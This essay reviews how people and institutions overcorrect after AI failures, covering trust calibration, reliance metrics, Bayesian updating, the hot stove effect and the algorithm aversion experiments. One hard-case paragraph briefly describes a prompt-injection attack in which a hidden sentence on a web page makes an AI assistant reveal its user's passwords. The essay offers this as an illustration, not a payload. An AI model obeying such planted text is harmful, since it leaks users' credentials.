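# Overcorrection after AI Failures and Its Costs for Safe Adoption

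## Trust, reliance and the two ways to get them wrong

AI software now marks suspected bleeds on head scans and writes much of the code that programmers ship. In many such settings, a person makes the final decision and must judge how far to rely on a system that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong. When a system fails visibly, its users may stop using it, or their employer or government may ban it. Such a reaction can be sound, but it is an overcorrection when it is larger, broader or longer-lasting than the stakes and the evidence from the failure justify.

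How often do people and institutions overcorrect after an AI failure, and what do they lose by doing so? Does swinging between heavy reliance and refusal make them worse at catching AI errors than steady skepticism matched to the evidence would?

### An attitude and a behavior

Researchers distinguish trusting a system from relying on it, although the two mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that studies of AI still cite, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output.

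Lee and See use a model from social psychology to relate trust to reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which is trust. The attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior, which is reliance, if circumstances allow. Often they don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is more trouble than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

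The measured link between trust and reliance is fairly weak. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier experiments and judged the average correlation across people to be quite low. A newer experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found a moderate correlation (r = .425) between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI and how often they took its advice, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Lee and See describe an odder result from 1993, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

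Far more programmers use AI tools than trust their accuracy. The share of developers using these tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which draws on the programming forum's yearly surveys. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of respondents to the 2025 survey distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. These findings are consistent, because a programmer can doubt an assistant's code but still use it every day and run tests on all of it.

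The two errors that matter most here are overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance means following the system where it is wrong and where a check, or one's own judgment, would have done better. For example, a radiologist overrelies if she signs off a scan without looking at it because the software passed it as clear, when a bleed is visible. Underreliance means rejecting the system, or leaving it unused, where it would have done better than the alternative actually used. At four in the morning, that alternative may be a tired junior doctor rather than the best radiologist in the building.

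### From misuse and disuse to calibration

This two-sided view is older than current AI. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used four terms for the ways people deal with automation. Three of them are *use*, operators voluntarily switching automation on or off; *misuse*, overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions; and *disuse*, neglect or underuse.

They wrote that disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often occur because the design ignores how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and an alarm always detects it but also goes off on 1% of healthy flights. Pilots will hear about ten false alarms for every true one. A crew that starts ignoring the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will still miss the real fault.

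Their fourth term, *abuse*, describes what designers and managers do when they automate whatever they can without due regard for human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. This can lead to both misuse and disuse, so some of what looks like a user's bad judgment starts with the people who designed or installed the system.

Lee and See took over the pair of misuse and disuse and asked what trust would have to be like to avoid both. They had cases on each side. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See's answer has three parts:

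- *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which may lead to misuse; trust below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large change in the system barely moves the person's trust.
- *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments, or to the system as a whole over the long run.

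Trust has become harder to make specific with general-purpose AI. A language model may summarize long documents well and fail at a task that children find easy, so a single judgment of the whole system will be wrong for some tasks. Calibrated use, the behavioral counterpart of calibrated trust, means deciding how much to rely on the system and how much to check it based on how reliable it is for that kind of case and how serious an error would be.

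### Oversight

Reliance concerns one person and one output. Oversight is the wider work of checking a system's outputs and conduct, catching errors, and being able to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The paper describes three increasingly demanding levels. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. At the top, the person corrects errors and leaves good outputs alone, so that the person and system together do better than either would alone. An overseer who rejects good outputs fails at this level, as does one who accepts bad ones. The paper also notes that human intervention can introduce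 errors and biases.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, gives more attention to overreliance than to underreliance. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt. The article also requires them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely, but it has no matching warning about underreliance. Overreliance also gets more attention in research. Of the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of overreliance and 8 a measure of underreliance.

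### How researchers measure reliance

In the simplest design, people choose between a human adviser and an algorithm, or among several AI systems. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses this design for personal and moral questions. So does much of the research on algorithm aversion, the preference for a human judge over an algorithm that does at least as well. The choice shows which adviser people prefer, but not how they would treat a particular piece of advice or whether they would have combined the sources if allowed to.

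Researchers can measure reliance on a finer scale by asking how much people would pay to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool at drawing diagrams, then had them bid to use it on new tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one error and 21 cents among those who had seen five. But a low bid may reflect dislike of gambling as much as doubt about the tool. Participants also had no option of drawing the diagram themselves, so the method doesn't compare the AI with their own work.

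Researchers usually measure reliance on numerical advice by the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 from the AI and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Whether 0.25 is too little or too much depends on how accurate the AI and the person are, which the weight of advice doesn't measure.

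For tasks with discrete answers, most experiments use a judge-advisor setup, in which the participant answers, sees the AI's answer, and then may revise. Four scores come out of it, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

- *Agreement fraction*: final answers that match the AI's, divided by all answers.
- *Switch fraction*: answers changed to match the AI's, divided by all initial disagreements.
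- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose an AI and an unaided person each judge 100 cases with yes-or-no answers. The AI is right on 90 and the person on 80. Both are right on 72, only the AI on 18, only the person on 8, and neither on 2. They therefore disagree on 26 cases, and if the person then sees the AI's answers, their final accuracy depends on whose answer they choose in those cases.

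| The person | Right answers | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Right advice followed (relative AI reliance) | Wrong advice rejected (relative self-reliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never follows the AI | 80 | 74% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| follows it in 18 of the 26 disagreements, picked at random | about 87 | 92% | 69% | 69% | 31% |
| always follows it | 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| always knows which of the two is right | 98 | 92% | 69% | 100% | 100% |

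Agreement fraction is the worst measure. A person who ignores the AI still "agrees" with it 74% of the time, because the two would have given the same answer anyway. Switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only disagreements, but it is 69% both for the person who picks at random and for the one with perfect judgment, who gets about 11 more answers right. Either of the last two columns is enough to tell these two people apart, but both are needed to identify perfect judgment, because a person who always follows the AI also scores 100% for right advice followed, and a person who never follows it also scores 100% for wrong advice rejected.

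The paired scores leave out the 2 cases where the person and the AI are both wrong, which is where an outside check would be most useful. They are also based on hindsight, so someone who accepts a wrong answer from a 90%-accurate system with no sign of an error gets the same score as someone who ignored an obvious warning. And they require people to record a first answer before they see the advice, which few people do at work.

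That last condition mostly fails with chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts the AI's output, that users keep some sentences and discard others, and that many questions people bring to a chatbot have no agreed right answer. They suggest tracking how much of the AI's text remains in the final draft, whether users open the sources, and whether they got what they came for. The laboratory evidence is also limited because 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices, and few followed reliance over time.

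### More trust and better use

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person sides with the AI from how well the person chooses when to do so. Its baseline is the score of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher, which is 90 in this example. Its benchmark is the best score a rational decision-maker could reach with the available information. Here that is 98, on the generous assumption that the information always reveals whether the AI or the person is right. With poorer information, the benchmark would be closer to 90.

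The rational decision-maker sides with the AI in 18 of the 26 disagreements. The person who always follows the AI sides with it in all 26 and loses 8 answers against the benchmark, all from relying on it too often. The random picker sides with the AI the right number of times, 18, but loses about 11 answers by doing so on the wrong occasions. The random picker's score of 87 looks like simple underreliance because it is below the AI's own 90, but half of the lost answers come from accepting wrong advice.

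Now suppose a training course persuades people to side with the AI more often but teaches them nothing about where it errs. If a person sides with the AI in a share *p* of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the expected score is 80 + 10*p*. Raising *p* from one half to one increases the expected score from 85 to 90. But the person rejected about 4 of the AI's 10 wrong answers before the course and rejects none afterwards, so they no longer contribute to oversight.

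*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. There was no sign that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

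Counting right answers also treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose the 8 cases that only the person gets right are bleeds that the software misses, and the 18 that only the software gets right are healthy scans on which the person would order a needless second test. A person who always follows the software then misses those 8 bleeds, while one who never follows it orders those 18 needless tests. If a missed bleed does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a needless test, ignoring the software is better than always following it, even though the software is more accurate than the person.

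## How much one failure should change a judgment

A reaction to an AI failure can go beyond what the evidence and the stakes justify in three ways. Suppose scan-reading software misses a bleed and the radiologists who use it start to ignore it. They have overcorrected if any of these is true:

- *Size*: they now believe that the software misses bleeds far more often than the evidence suggests.
- *Breadth*: they also stop trusting it on fractures, or stop trusting another company's dictation tool.
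- *Duration*: they still refuse to use it two years later, after the maker has fixed the fault and hundreds of test scans have gone well.

To call a reaction too large, we need some idea of how large it should have been. The usual standard is Bayes' rule. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used it in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* to judge how people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy. The rule starts with how probable a hypothesis seemed beforehand (the prior), then raises or lowers that probability according to how much more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

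### Learning from a track record

In the simplest case, every attempt is a success or a failure, and the system has one long-run success rate, which the user doesn't know. A count of successes, *s*, and a count of failures, *f*, can represent what the user believes about that rate. The counted cases may be real past ones, or imagined ones that stand for what the user knew from elsewhere. Expected reliability is *s*/(*s* + *f*), and each new result adds one to the matching count. Bayes' rule gives exactly this procedure if the user's prior is a beta distribution.

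A record equivalent to 95 successes and 5 failures gives an expected reliability of 95%. One more failure lowers it to 95/101, or about 94%. A record of 9 successes and 1 failure gives 90%, and one more failure lowers it to 9/11, or about 82%. The same failure should therefore lower the estimate almost nine times as much for a user with the short record. If a user with the long record also drops to 82%, they have reacted as though the system had failed 16 times in a row.

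When a system is usually right, a failure should change a judgment of it more than a success does. If it has succeeded in 95 of 100 tries, one more success raises its success rate from 95% to 95.05%, while a failure lowers it to 94.06%, a change 19 times as large. Someone who dwells on a reliable tool's failures is therefore not necessarily judging it unfairly.

The standard sets where a judgment should end up, which may be far from where it started. A manager who assumed without evidence that a tool was 99.9% reliable may need to lower that estimate a lot after one error. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that insiders may learn little from scandals and disasters, but people who had never formed a view of the risk can rightly learn a great deal.

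People can also react too little. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Participants changed their judgments in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but only by about half as much as it prescribes.

### When one failure points to a fault

Counting successes and failures assumes that errors occur at a single rate, but a system may have a fault that affects one kind of task. Suppose an office is about to use an AI assistant to read dates off scanned forms, which it has never tried before. The office thinks there is a 2% chance that the assistant is "broken" for this kind of task and will get half the forms wrong. Otherwise, it will get 2% of them wrong.

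Suppose there is a 2% chance that the assistant is broken and misreads half of all forms, and a 98% chance that it works and misreads 2% of them. Before any trial, the expected error rate is 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 2.96%, or about 3%. Of that 2.96%, 1.00 point comes from the possibility that the assistant is broken and 1.96 points from ordinary error in a working system. If the assistant misreads the first form, the chance that it is broken therefore rises to 1.00/2.96, or about 34%. The expected error rate on the next form is then 0.34 × 0.50 + 0.66 × 0.02, or about 18%.

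Each success then brings the estimates back down:

| What the office has seen | Chance the assistant is broken | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| one failure | 33.8% | 18.2% |
| then one success | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| two successes | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| three successes | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| four successes | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| five successes | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The office is right to expect six times as many errors after one failure. An immediate second failure would raise the chance of "broken" to 93%. But the evidence concerns only this kind of task, and five checked successes in a row are enough to cancel the effect of one failure. Giving up on the assistant for good after the first failure would be an overcorrection, because the odds are still about two to one that it works.

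Past experience with the same kind of task greatly affects the result. If the assistant had read ten forms correctly before its first error, the chance of "broken" after the error would be about 0.06%. One failure should therefore change a judgment a lot mainly when the use is new or the system has recently changed.

How much one failure should change a judgment also depends on how much more likely the failure is under one explanation than under another. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* argues that a single shocking event should usually change beliefs very little. In its example, someone considers two theories equally likely, one giving a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak and the other 10%. If such a pandemic happens, the person's estimate for the next decade should rise only from about 21% to 27.5%, because the event is only about three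 times as likely under the first theory as under the second. A misread form is stronger evidence that an assistant is broken, since it is 25 times as likely from a broken assistant as from a working one.

The essay accepts several exceptions, including events that reveal a flaw in one's model of the world and events one had thought nearly impossible. In other cases, it warns that people who learn as hard as they can from each disaster "yo-yo back and forth forever" between opposite mistakes.

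### How far distrust should spread

The same arithmetic can show how much a failure on one task should change the expected error rate on another, if the office can estimate how often the faults occur together. Suppose the office also uses the assistant to summarize contracts, again with a prior 2% chance that it is broken for that task. If one in ten assistants that are broken for forms is also broken for contracts, the misread form should raise the expected error rate on contracts from 3.0% to 4.2%. If eight in ten are, it should rise to about 15%.

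Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user starts afresh with each task. In their experiment, people who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. This carryover is an error only if performance on one task does little to predict performance on the next. Their simulation set accuracy separately for each task, but a real model's abilities share training data and code, so some carryover is reasonable.

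A failure in one company's system also gives some reason to distrust other companies' systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models, even those from different developers.

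These figures leave out cases where one model fails and the other is right, which matter most to someone deciding whether to switch systems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a newer measure that includes them. It divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Until someone measures this overlap for the task at hand, a chatbot's mistake is a reason to test a rival on the same question. It gives little reason to distrust a very different kind of software, such as a program that reads scans.

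### Why distrust lasts

Suppose a thousand offices try the form-reading assistant, each with its own version and the same 2% risk that it is broken. About 30 will see it fail on the first form, and about 20 of those 30 have a version that works. If all 30 stop using it, those 20 will never find out that theirs worked. Meanwhile, about ten offices have a broken version that happened to get the first form right. They keep using it and soon discover the fault.

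Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect and shows that it persists even if people sample less after a bad start rather than stopping. In one example, a learner takes two samples of something whose true average payoff is zero, then ten more if the first two average above zero but only one more if they average below zero. The final average is below zero about 59% of the time. Learners who apply Bayes' rule perfectly are right on average, but if they sample less after bad news, most of them still end up with an estimate that is too low.

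Distrust of an AI system can last longer than is justified without anyone reasoning badly. The remedy is to keep collecting evidence after a failure, for instance by running the system in the background and comparing its answers with the ones people use.

Even continued use may not provide the evidence needed to judge a machine. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023) models a supervisor who learns whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. For example, a doctor finds out whether the machine's reading was correct only if they order a biopsy. Under some conditions, the supervisor in this model never stops regularly overruling the machine and never determines whether it is the better judge.

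### Belief and action

Even when people adjust their beliefs about a system by degrees, as they should, their decision to use it or drop it often changes all at once. Suppose the clerk who would otherwise read the forms makes errors on 10% of them. The assistant is the better choice when its expected error rate is 3%, the worse choice when that rate rises to 18%, and the better choice again after two successes. A sudden drop in use therefore doesn't prove that people overcorrected.

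A temporary pause can also be right even when abandoning the assistant would be wrong. Suppose 1,000 forms remain after the assistant's first mistake. If the office keeps using the assistant, it should expect about 182 errors. If it hands everything to the clerk, it should expect 100. It could instead pause, run the assistant on 20 old forms whose dates it already knows, and then choose between the two. A broken assistant would misread about ten of them and a working one probably none, so the test leaves little doubt about which kind the office has. With this plan, the office should expect about 47 errors in the remaining 1,000 forms.

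Researchers also have to measure belief and action separately. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people whose stated belief doesn't change after feedback, people whose belief changes too little, and people whose belief changes but whose reliance doesn't. A survey of beliefs after a failure would miss the last problem.

A decision-maker's own interests can also lead to overcorrection. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) consider a hypothetical hospital deciding whether to use software for finding cancer. They score the outcomes at 0.40 with the software and 0.18 without it, so using it is clearly better. They then assume that reviews uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of the software and 1% of those caught because of it, and that an uncovered miss exposes the hospital to severe reprimands and lawsuits. The hospital's score with the software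 falls to about 0.15, which makes dropping it the rational choice for the hospital. If patients' interests count among the stakes, as they should, dropping the software after one such miss is still an overcorrection. The hospital's incentives would be the cause, so better statistics wouldn't fix it.

A strong public reaction may also correct an older failure to act. *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* grants that a scandal can let people who already wanted reform act together, because each sees that the others are ready. If a company's safeguards were inadequate before an accident, tightening them afterwards is overdue, even if the accident provided little new evidence.

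### Hard cases

**A blatant error.** A person who can't count the wheels on a bicycle probably can't repair one. People tend to apply the same reasoning to machines, and Anthis and colleagues predicted that errors on easy tasks would put users off more than errors on hard ones, partly because they make users less sure how the tool will perform. The inference is weaker for AI, whose abilities are more uneven than a person's. A blatant error justifies strong doubt about similar tasks, and testing the system on harder tasks before relying on it for them. A supervisor is also most likely to catch this kind of error, so it may do less harm than a plausible one. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, suggests two signs of an "obvious" mistake: all the participants agree with one another and the AI disagrees, or a participant who was already very confident barely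 moves after seeing the AI's advice. Both signs depend on what people believe, so they can also appear when the AI is right and the people are wrong.

If one radiologist misses a bleed, her colleagues might well have caught it. If a program misses it because of a design flaw, every hospital running that program has the same flaw. The stakes are therefore much larger, which justifies warning all users immediately. But a thousand reports of the same miss on the same kind of scan are closer to evidence of one fault than of a thousand separate faults.

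Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the US Federal Aviation Administration issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive covers all products of that design but specifies particular inspections, limits and repairs, and owners of other designs can keep flying.

A single disaster, however severe, may be weak evidence of how often such disasters will happen. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At that human rate, one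 would expect about three deaths over this distance, so a single death would be no evidence that the cars are worse than people. The comparison is rough because, as Quartz (2026) notes, Waymo's cars keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

A catastrophe can still reveal a specific fault. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. California withdrew Cruise's license, and GM took the cars off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo point out that the accident didn't contradict statistics published about a week earlier, which showed 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven taxis had. That is true of the accident rate, but the accident also showed that a car could start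 moving with a person trapped underneath, and other cars with the same software would presumably have done the same. That was a good reason to stop the fleet until Cruise had fixed the behavior, though a weak one for abandoning self-driving taxis.

A good track record is reassuring only if future cases will resemble past ones, and an attacker who can repeat a failure can make sure they don't. Suppose someone finds that a sentence hidden in a web page makes an AI assistant reveal its user's passwords. Even if the assistant has read a million pages safely, the attacker can now put that sentence wherever it will do the most harm, so neither that record nor five more successes on ordinary pages would be reassuring. Immediately blocking the assistant from the open web for all users is proportionate until testers have tried the attack and variants of it on a repaired version. Banning it from work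 on the office's own files would be too broad, unless outsiders can plant text there too.

When a developer releases a new model, the old model's failures should count for less, and so should its successes. Suppose a user decides that the old model's 95 successes and 5 failures are worth only a tenth as much as evidence about the new one. The expected reliability is still 95%, but the new model's first failure lowers it to about 86%, instead of the 94% it would be if the old record counted in full. People overcorrect for too long when they cite a three-year-old blunder against a current system or refuse to retest the system. The developer should show that the fault is gone. Aviation rules are similar in that an airworthiness directive still applies to an aircraft after its owner has altered the affected part.

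If nobody knows how often humans make the same mistake, nobody can tell whether dropping an AI tool over it was an overcorrection. Suppose a court's translation software garbles one witness statement in 20, and nobody has ever checked the court's interpreters, who might garble one in 50 or one in ten. We can still judge whether people's beliefs about the software changed too much after a mistake, but not whether the court was wrong to drop it. To find out, the court should have the software and the interpreters translate the same sample of statements, and have someone grade the results without knowing which translations came from the software.

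### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of these calculations need numbers that people seldom have, such as the 2% prior chance of a serious fault. Supporters of precaution conclude that a failure should shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm even when the science is unsettled, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. For AI, this would mean withdrawing a system after a serious failure until its developer had shown it to be safe.

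In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. Regulating creates risks and so does doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. He thinks people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks. With AI, they are likely to overlook the errors people make without it. For example, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) estimated that keeping self-driving cars off the road until they are nearly flawless could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over time. That forecast rests on uncertain assumptions, which strengthens Sunstein's point that waiting isn't a safe default.

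Sunstein's argument succeeds against the strong principle, but it doesn't show that using AI and going without it are equally uncertain. People often have long experience with the older way of working and know roughly how badly it can go, while a new AI system may fail in ways nobody has thought of. This difference matters little when the worst outcome is limited and errors can be corrected, but it is a good reason to demand more evidence before resuming use when the harm could be vast or permanent.

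A decision does not always need exact probabilities. Suppose the office knows only that the prior chance of a broken assistant was between 0.5% and 10%. After one misread form, the expected error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. Anywhere in that range, the sensible response is to stop relying on the assistant for forms, keep using it for other work it has done well, and test it on a batch of old forms. Even with a 10% prior, eight correct forms in a row would bring the chance that the assistant is broken below 2%.

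Such a test works because a broken assistant fails often. If the feared fault would kill someone once in a million uses, the system would almost certainly pass any test of practical length even if it had the fault. Users would then need other grounds for confidence, such as an engineering explanation of why the failure can't recur or a safeguard that limits the damage if it does.

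## What people do after seeing an algorithm err

The best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's mistakes comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The model was the better bet in every experiment, but people who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, bet on it less often than people who had not.

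### A bet on a model or a person

In the first experiment, 361 people in a laboratory played the part of a business school's admissions officer. They read details from real applications and predicted each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same predictions, using data on hundreds of past students.

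The researchers then divided participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts. A third group saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true answer each time. A control group had no practice round. Everyone then had ten more students to forecast, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth would earn $1. Before starting, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

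The other four experiments varied this design:

- *Payment*: 206 people all saw both forecasters, and the researchers tried three payment rules.
- *Task*: 410 people online, and then 1,036 in a larger repeat, ranked US states by the number of airline passengers who departed from them. They had up to ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast.
- *Rival*: 354 people did the first experiment's task, but chose between the model and another participant instead of between the model and themselves.

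People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in predictions about students and 90–97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. In the first experiment, people would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both perform, and 610 of them saw the model make the smaller average error. As a group, these 741 were still among the least likely to choose the model.

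That 83% combines quite different experiments. Judging from the paper's sample sizes, about 91% of those who saw both forecasters in the airline experiments saw the model do better, compared with 61 of 90 (68%) in the first student experiment. The other 29 students had seen themselves do at least as well as the model, so they had some reason to choose themselves. When Dietvorst and colleagues excluded everyone who hadn't seen the model do better, the effect remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments but not in the smaller airline one.

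The effect also varied in strength across the paper's experiments. Based on the test statistics, the correlation between having seen both forecasters and avoiding the model was 0.38 in the first student experiment, 0.23 in the experiment where the model's rival was another participant, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. The effect was weakest in the airline experiments, where the model outperformed the human forecasters by the most. People may have noticed how much better it was, although these experiments also differed in other ways, such as having a single paid forecast.

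### What they believed and what they chose

The researchers also asked participants what they expected of each forecaster. In the first experiment, one question was how often each would come within the 5 percentiles that earned a dollar:

| What participants had seen in practice | Expected success rate of the model | Expected success rate of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| only their own forecasts | 47.6% | 27.2% |
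| only the model's forecasts | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| *actual rate in the paid round* | *17.8%* | *13.8%* |

People started out expecting far too much of the model. Those who saw it perform then expected much less, but their estimates were still too high, so by this measure their beliefs didn't overcorrect.

People who saw only the model's forecasts misread its failures. They expected 18 points less of the model than the control group did and only 4 points less of themselves, so they believed they would forecast better than the model. But when a model built on hundreds of records keeps making errors, one likely explanation is that the task is hard for anyone. Someone following Bayes' rule would have lowered both estimates. People who saw only their own forecasts made the opposite mistake, lowering their estimate of themselves by 10 points but not their estimate of the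 model.

People who saw both forecasters estimated the difference between them most accurately. They expected the model to succeed about 5 points more often than they would themselves, and the actual gap was 4. But across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform usually bet on the human.

In the first experiment, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale and their confidence in themselves at 2.70. Participants who had seen both perform gave ratings of 2.63 and 2.66. Their confidence in the model was lower than the control group's, but still about equal to their confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

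In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen how both they and the model performed were still more confident in the model, which was the better forecaster. They rated their confidence in it at 3.36 and in themselves at 2.90. The reaction to seeing the model err was also milder. Among the 795 people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it perform still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

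The researchers collected all of these answers after participants had placed their bets, so some people may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit what they had just chosen.

The 15 practice forecasts were weak evidence about whether the model or the participant would earn more. At the success rates in the table, the model would come within 5 percentiles about 2.7 times in 15 and the participant about 2.1 times. With so few successes, about half of the participants would match or beat the model on this count by chance. What participants already knew about the model favored it and should have counted for more, so someone who would have bet on the model before the practice round usually had little reason to switch afterwards.

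By the standard set earlier, many of these people overcorrected in their actions, but it is much less clear that they overcorrected in their beliefs. The average cost was only 40 cents out of a possible $10.

Overconfidence also contributed to people's reluctance to use the model, and no change to the model would have altered how they judged their own ability. In the experiment on payment rules, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, a much easier target. They were less likely than the other participants to choose the model. They had about as much confidence in the model as the others did, but more in themselves (3.20 compared with 2.67).

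### Before and after bad advice

In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) measured how much people used forecasting advice from a human or a computer. This measure can show whether people start to ignore a machine's advice or merely use less of it, which a bet on one forecaster or the other can't. They found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of the computer's advice significantly more than their use of the human's.

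In a follow-up experiment in *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) replaced the adviser halfway through. The 308 participants whose answers he analyzed made 20 forecasts about hospital supplies, such as what share of next month's latex gloves should be in the smaller sizes. The first adviser was either an experienced surgeon or a forecasting program, and the replacement was either a new human or a new program.

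When a program replaced the surgeon, people at first used its advice more than when a program replaced another program. After it gave bad advice, they used it less. A program that takes over a person's job, as happens in many workplaces that adopt AI, may therefore start with more trust than other software and lose more of it after a mistake.

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only whether the label attributed it to an algorithm or to other people. They measured the weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted). People gave more weight to the "algorithm" on all three of the tasks below:

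| Task | Weight given to people's advice | Weight given to the algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|
| guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| predicting a song's place in the charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for decision research, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected participants to give 14 points less weight to the algorithm than to other people. Participants gave it about 11 points more.

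One reason for the apparent conflict is that these participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, who hadn't seen the model perform either, preferred the model or were indifferent. They add that researchers have often cited Dietvorst's paper as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, although it was about the effect of seeing one err. The two sets of findings are compatible if people start fairly willing to use an algorithm and become less willing after seeing its mistakes.

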